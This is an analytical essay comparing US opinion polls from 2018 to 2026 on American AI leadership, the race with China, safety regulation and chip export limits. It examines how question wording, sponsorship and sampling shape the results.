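In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 43 percent called it extremely or very important (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

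Two surveys from 2025 had much higher headline figures. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 people that spring, in which 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Gallup ran the other with SCSP, the group Eric Schmidt founded to continue the NSCAI's work. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

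Most of the difference comes from which answers each organization counted. Pew's headline figure leaves out the 34 percent who called American leadership "somewhat important". Including them brings the total to 77 percent, close to Gallup's. RAND counted everyone above the middle of its scale. Counting only scores of 9 and 10 would have given about 44 percent, close to Pew's headline figure. So roughly three-quarters of Americans see at least some value in leading, and fewer than half feel strongly about it.

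People also answer differently on a numbered scale. In RAND's survey, 37 percent gave American leadership a 10, defined as "critical to U.S. national interest". In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), only 22 percent called it "extremely important". Because the questions differ so much, these surveys can't show whether opinion changed between 2025 and 2026.

RAND asked whether the public shares the Trump administration's view of AI as a contest that the country must win, and its answer, "a resounding yes", goes further than the evidence. Its main questions were about how important American leadership was and how much a Chinese lead would concern people (72 percent again gave a score of 6 or more). Someone could give high scores to both and still be unwilling to give up much to win.

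American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, asked about the race directly. In May 2026 YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters for it and let them reject the idea of a race altogether:

| How important is winning the AI race with China? | Share |
|---|---|
| Very important | 32% |
| Somewhat important | 18% |
| Not important | 10% |
| AI is not a race | 25% |
| Not sure | 15% |

American Compass reports in its summary that 54 percent called winning important, but the figures in its chart add up to 50 percent. A quarter of voters chose an answer that rejected the idea of a race. That answer also included the claim that "everyone benefits from technological progress", so it didn't suit people who doubted the race because they thought AI was dangerous for everyone.

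In the Gallup survey, 85 percent agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already underway. The two results are compatible, because people can believe that countries are competing without believing that one of them has to win.

### Age, sex and familiarity with AI

Pew found that people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to consider American leadership very important. Among those under 30, more people considered it unimportant than very important.

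| Group | Extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 36% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 16% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 11% |
| Men | 50% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 25% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 50% | 18% |
| No bachelor's degree | 39% | 24% |

Young people's views of China may be part of the reason. In the American Compass survey, 68 percent of Gen Z voters (born in 1997 or later) wanted to encourage Chinese companies to invest in the United States, compared with 41 percent of all voters. The survey included only 122 Gen Z voters, so their figure could easily be off by 9 points, but the gap is 27 points.

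RAND also found that men, older people and those with more education rated American leadership as more important. So did people more familiar with AI, even after RAND adjusted for sex, age and education. Adjusting for age matters because young people use AI most and care least about American leadership. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that, in a Fox News poll, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those 65 and over to use AI at least monthly.

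RAND found that familiarity with AI made no difference to how much people worried about a Chinese lead. It took this to mean that the worry comes from people's general view of China rather than their knowledge of AI. That interpretation is reasonable, and it would also help explain why young people, who are friendlier to China, are less interested in beating it. But RAND asked people to rate their own familiarity, and many who are comfortable with ChatGPT know little about what Chinese AI can do.

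### Who do Americans think is ahead?

American companies build the best models, and the United States has far more computing power than China, but few Americans seem to know it. Pew found in June 2026 that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was. Another 18 percent considered the two countries about equal, and 33 percent were not sure.

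But in a poll published the same month by the London consultancy Public First, 51 percent of Americans thought the United States was ahead, according to Futurism.

Pew and Public First asked different questions. Pew asked which country was "more advanced" in "developing artificial intelligence" and offered "about equally advanced" and "not sure" as answers. Public First asked about AI "capability and innovation". "Innovation" may have made people think of Silicon Valley, and "more advanced" of China's high-speed trains and electric cars. Pew's "not sure" option can't explain the gap by itself, because even if everyone who chose it had named the United States, the American share would have reached only 45 percent.

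Pew's result is probably the better guide to what Americans believe, because Pew recruits its panel by random sampling and publishes the full question and every answer. Other surveys also suggest that Americans have little confidence in their country's position. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 22 percent thought the United States was falling behind other countries in AI, 34 percent thought it was keeping pace and 12 percent thought it was moving ahead.

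Americans were already unsure in 2018 whether the United States led China in AI research. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a survey report from Oxford University, found that 46 percent of people asked about American AI research rated it above average or best in the world compared with other industrialized countries. Among a separate group asked about China's research, 52 percent gave it one of those ratings.

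Some reports of these polls claim more than the figures show. Constantin (2026), in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, wrote that a "clear majority" in 11 of Public First's 15 countries put China ahead, including Canada, Britain and France. Flanders-China's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports only that the share in those three countries was at least 40 percent, so this may have been the most common answer there but not a majority view.

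Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reported that 15 percent of Americans were confident the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade, whereas nearly half thought in 1965 that the country was ahead of Russia in space. This comparison exaggerates the fall in confidence because it sets a forecast about AI against a judgment of who was ahead in space at the time.

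Pew's figures suggest that the people who think China is ahead are not the keenest to catch up. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43 percent to 30) and much less likely to think American leadership very important. The same was true of women compared with men. Warnings that the United States is losing may therefore do little to persuade people who care little about American leadership.

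### What do people choose when goals conflict?

Trade-off questions test how much people would give up for American leadership.

In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80 percent of respondents chose having the government maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent chose having it develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. There were few federal AI rules to maintain in 2025, so many people were probably expressing support for rules in general.

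Fox News mentioned China in its poll question that December. About 8 in 10 voters favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks to the United States, and about 2 in 10 favored moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Men, Republicans, conservatives and people 65 and over were more likely than others to favor moving fast, but a majority of each group preferred caution.

In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked voters more explicitly about the risk of falling behind China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most voters would rather have stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favored stricter rules than opposed them. The company's summary gives no percentages for this question, so the majority could be narrow or large.

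*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents in a September 2026 Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries.

Two other polls are useful for comparison. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, surveyed voters in June 2024, and Time reported the results. Quinnipiac University asked adults in September 2026 about independent safety standards and published the answers in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

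| Date | Poll and sample | Choice offered (paraphrased) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute, voters | A careful, controlled approach, or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose careful |
| March 2025 | Change Research, 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules at home, even if American companies become less competitive globally | Majority for stricter rules |
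| 2025 | Gallup with SCSP, adults | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| December 2025 | Fox News, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| April 2026 | Change Research, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | Majority for stricter rules |
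| September 2026 | Politico | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac, adults | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

Mentioning China seems to increase support for developing AI quickly. In Gallup's poll, which didn't mention China, about 10 percent of people who picked a side chose speed. In Fox's poll, which mentioned China, about 20 percent did. But Fox also interviewed registered voters instead of all adults, and it presented the alternative to speed as being careful, which few people would object to.

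The wording of the AI Policy Institute's question favored caution even more. It described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so voters worried about China had a reason to choose it. When another question in the same poll mentioned outpacing China, respondents still preferred caution, but by 50 percent to 23 percent.

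Slowing AI development is popular when pollsters don't mention a downside. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same month, Politico found people divided when slowing down might mean falling behind. But Change Research found majority support for stricter rules even when the lead might go to China.

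The combination of the two seems to divide people. A rule might slow companies down a little or not at all, and many people may doubt that it would make the country lose its lead. That loss is easier to imagine with a deliberate slowdown. Trump's supporters may also have been influenced by his response, since Politico published its results on September 16, days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and Trump rejected the idea.

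None of these questions specify how much ground the United States would lose. Scott Alexander estimated 1 or 2 percent, while opponents of regulation have warned of losing the race altogether. Some people who accept the risk of losing the lead probably don't believe it would happen. Others may think the United States has no lead, since only 12 percent of Americans told Pew that it was ahead.

### Who should make the rules?

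People who want AI regulated disagree about who should do it. In the Fox poll, 28 percent of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent chose state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

In a Gallup poll that let people choose more than one answer, 54 percent wanted the federal government to set rules for AI companies, and 53 percent wanted the companies to agree on shared rules. Only 16 percent thought each company should be free to make its own. A larger share, 72 percent, wanted independent experts to check AI systems before release.

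These results give little support to either side in the fight over state AI laws. Only a quarter of voters named the states as their preferred regulator, which supporters of preemption can cite, but about as few named Congress. Most people say they want rules, and replacing state laws with almost nothing would leave them without those rules.

### How much does China matter beside other goals?

From September 24 to 28, 2026, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked 2,140 adults about several goals at once. This is more revealing than asking about China alone, because a question about China prompts people to think about it.

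Competing with China came last among six goals for government AI policy that Americans rated by importance, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

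People could call every goal important, so the answers don't show what they would give up for each. Even without having to choose between goals, they rated competing with China lowest. They also had reason to think about it, because when the interviews began, Xi Jinping was in Washington and Trump was telling reporters that America had to stay ahead. The result is close to Pew's 43 percent from June.

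In the same poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Trump's approval rating on AI was 31 percent, but Democrats had little advantage on the issue. Twenty-three percent trusted them more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party.

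Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part, told the Associated Press that she didn't see why competition should stop the United States from being "more humane" about AI than just saying, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it." Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

### How partisan is it?

Republicans care more about winning than Democrats do, but most people in both parties want safety rules.

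| Opinion | Poll | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the AI race is very important | American Compass, May 2026 | 49% | 21% |
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Pew, June 2026 | 54% | 34% |
| The United States should not sell China any AI chips | American Compass, May 2026 | 67% | 50% |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 54% | 76% |
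| Keep safety rules even if development slows | Gallup, 2025 | 79% | 88% |

Republicans and Democrats differ most on the race itself and on the pace of development, and least on safety rules. In the AP-NORC poll, too, they gave about the same importance to human control and protecting workers, but Republicans rated competition with other countries higher and Democrats cared more about the environment.

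Opinion may have become more partisan since Trump returned to office. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of June 2024, when Biden was president, equal shares of Republicans and Democrats preferred caution to being first. By September 2026, Politico found Trump's voters especially concerned with keeping a lead. But these polls asked different questions, and showing a trend would require repeating the same question over several years.

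Many people outside the United States also want AI regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Political ideology made no difference across the whole sample, though it might within the United States. People in China may be cautious about what they tell a pollster, but if their answers are sincere, the Chinese public wants AI regulated, as the American public does.

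### Chips, trade and treaties

Most voters in American Compass's poll opposed selling China chips like Nvidia's H200, which Trump decided to allow. Fifty-eight percent wanted to ban all AI chip sales there, 33 percent would allow only chips a year or two behind the best, and 9 percent would allow the most advanced ones. The H200 falls roughly into the middle category, so at most about two in five voters supported selling it.

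American Compass campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced chips to China, and the wording of its question may have increased support for one. Voters first read that the United States was "far ahead" in advanced chips. They then read an argument for selling chips, followed by the opponents' argument, which added that China would never let an American company control its market. The opponents' argument also came last when the survey introduced the compromise of selling older chips. A more balanced question might reduce the majority for a ban, but it probably wouldn't make selling the best chips popular.

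The survey also asked supporters of restrictions which argument they found most convincing. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44 percent chose the danger of giving such powerful technology to an authoritarian government. Only 17 percent chose the argument that the United States is in a race with China and should build the biggest possible lead, while 21 percent thought none of the arguments was good. The race argument also came last among people who wanted to ban only the best chips. Politicians who talk of a race agree more on chip controls than on any other policy, but the race is not the main reason voters support them.

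Many of the same voters wanted better relations with China. The survey took place shortly before Trump visited Beijing, and 66 percent hoped he would seek a deal to increase economic cooperation, while 12 percent wanted him to take a hard line. Even among the most hawkish voters, who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales to China, 55 percent wanted more cooperation.

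Americans are more doubtful about agreements on AI. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, 74 percent of respondents, including 66 percent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI development. The wording may have raised the figure, since Americans might be less suspicious of "China" than of its Communist Party. But distrust near this level would be an obstacle for Amodei and others who want the two countries to slow down together, and would make ways of checking compliance essential.

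Americans would rather develop AI with friendly countries than alone. When Gallup asked how the United States should develop AI, 42 percent preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a smaller group of close allies, and 14 percent working alone. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to prefer a broad coalition (30 percent to 58 percent), but only 19 percent of Republicans preferred working alone.

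### Who paid for the polls?

Several poll sponsors had a stake in the results. American Compass, which favors a chip ban, found support for one, and the AI Policy Institute, which favors caution, found support for caution. These results aren't necessarily wrong, but both groups wrote questions that made their preferred answer attractive.

The poll is good evidence that Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI development somewhat, because Gallup's partner, SCSP, exists largely to make the United States more competitive with China and had a stake in the opposite result. However, SCSP doesn't oppose all regulation, and it could also welcome the finding that 79 percent want the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup and SCSP repeated their survey in June 2026 with 3,152 adults. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that more Americans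 now consider themselves knowledgeable about AI (68 percent, up from 60), but that trust in it is still low and optimism about its effects on the economy and jobs has declined.

RAND paid for its survey with its own income and philanthropic donations. Fox News hired a Democratic and a Republican polling firm to work together, which makes deliberate bias less likely, though a question can still be biased by accident.

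The samples also differ in quality. Pew, Gallup and NORC recruit their panel members at random, so people who would never volunteer for an online survey have a chance of being included. Fox drew its sample at random from a national voter list and reached most respondents by telephone. For American Compass, YouGov interviewed 1,039 people, matched them to a model of registered voters by age, sex, race and education, and kept 1,000. This method can work well for the country as a whole, but it depends more on the model being right than random sampling does.

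Results for small groups are less reliable in all of these surveys. American Compass's survey included 43 people from the oldest generation, so the margin of error for that group is about 15 points.

### Can talk of a race change people's minds?

An experiment can test this better than a comparison of polls, because everyone answers the same questions and people are randomly assigned the message they read. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's survey report from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes an experiment they ran in 2018 on the idea of an arms race with China.

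Everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some people then went straight to the questions. The others read one of three short news articles:

- **Staying ahead.** A senior National Security Council official argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- **Risk of war.** Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
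- **Common humanity.** An article with the same warning quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

All participants then judged two proposals. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both proposals, and the article about staying ahead made no clear difference. Only Musk's warning did, reducing agreement with the military proposal by 27 percent, according to the Center for the Governance of AI. People rated how strongly they agreed, so that figure is not the share who changed their minds.

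Hawking's article had no clear effect, although it gave much the same warning as Musk's. People may have found Musk more persuasive, or the appeal to common humanity in Hawking's article may have weakened its message. One result could also have stood out by chance, since there were three articles and two proposals to compare.

A more basic limit of the experiment as a test of race framing is that everyone had already read about an arms race, so Zhang and Dafoe could measure only what further arguments added. The article about staying ahead may have failed to change people's views because the introduction had already changed them. The experiment also took place in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, when most people had thought little about AI, and they might react differently now. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures paid for the research. Good Ventures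 is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and his interest in AI risk gave him some stake in whether warnings work.

America's New Majority Project asked people whether they preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, then repeated the question after asking them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for the fastest development rose 14 points, from about 19 percent to 33 percent.

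That is a large change for a single prompt, but the method probably exaggerates it. Respondents heard the same question twice, with a warning in between, so they could easily guess which way the pollster expected them to move. No comparison group answered the question twice without the warning. Even after hearing about the Chinese threat, two-thirds of respondents did not choose the fastest development.

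The increase is similar to the gap of about 10 points between the Gallup and Fox polls. Mentioning China may therefore persuade perhaps one American in ten to support faster development, at least while they are answering the survey. To measure the effect properly, a pollster could ask two random halves of a sample the same question, mentioning China to only one half, then ask everyone again a few weeks later to see whether the difference lasted.
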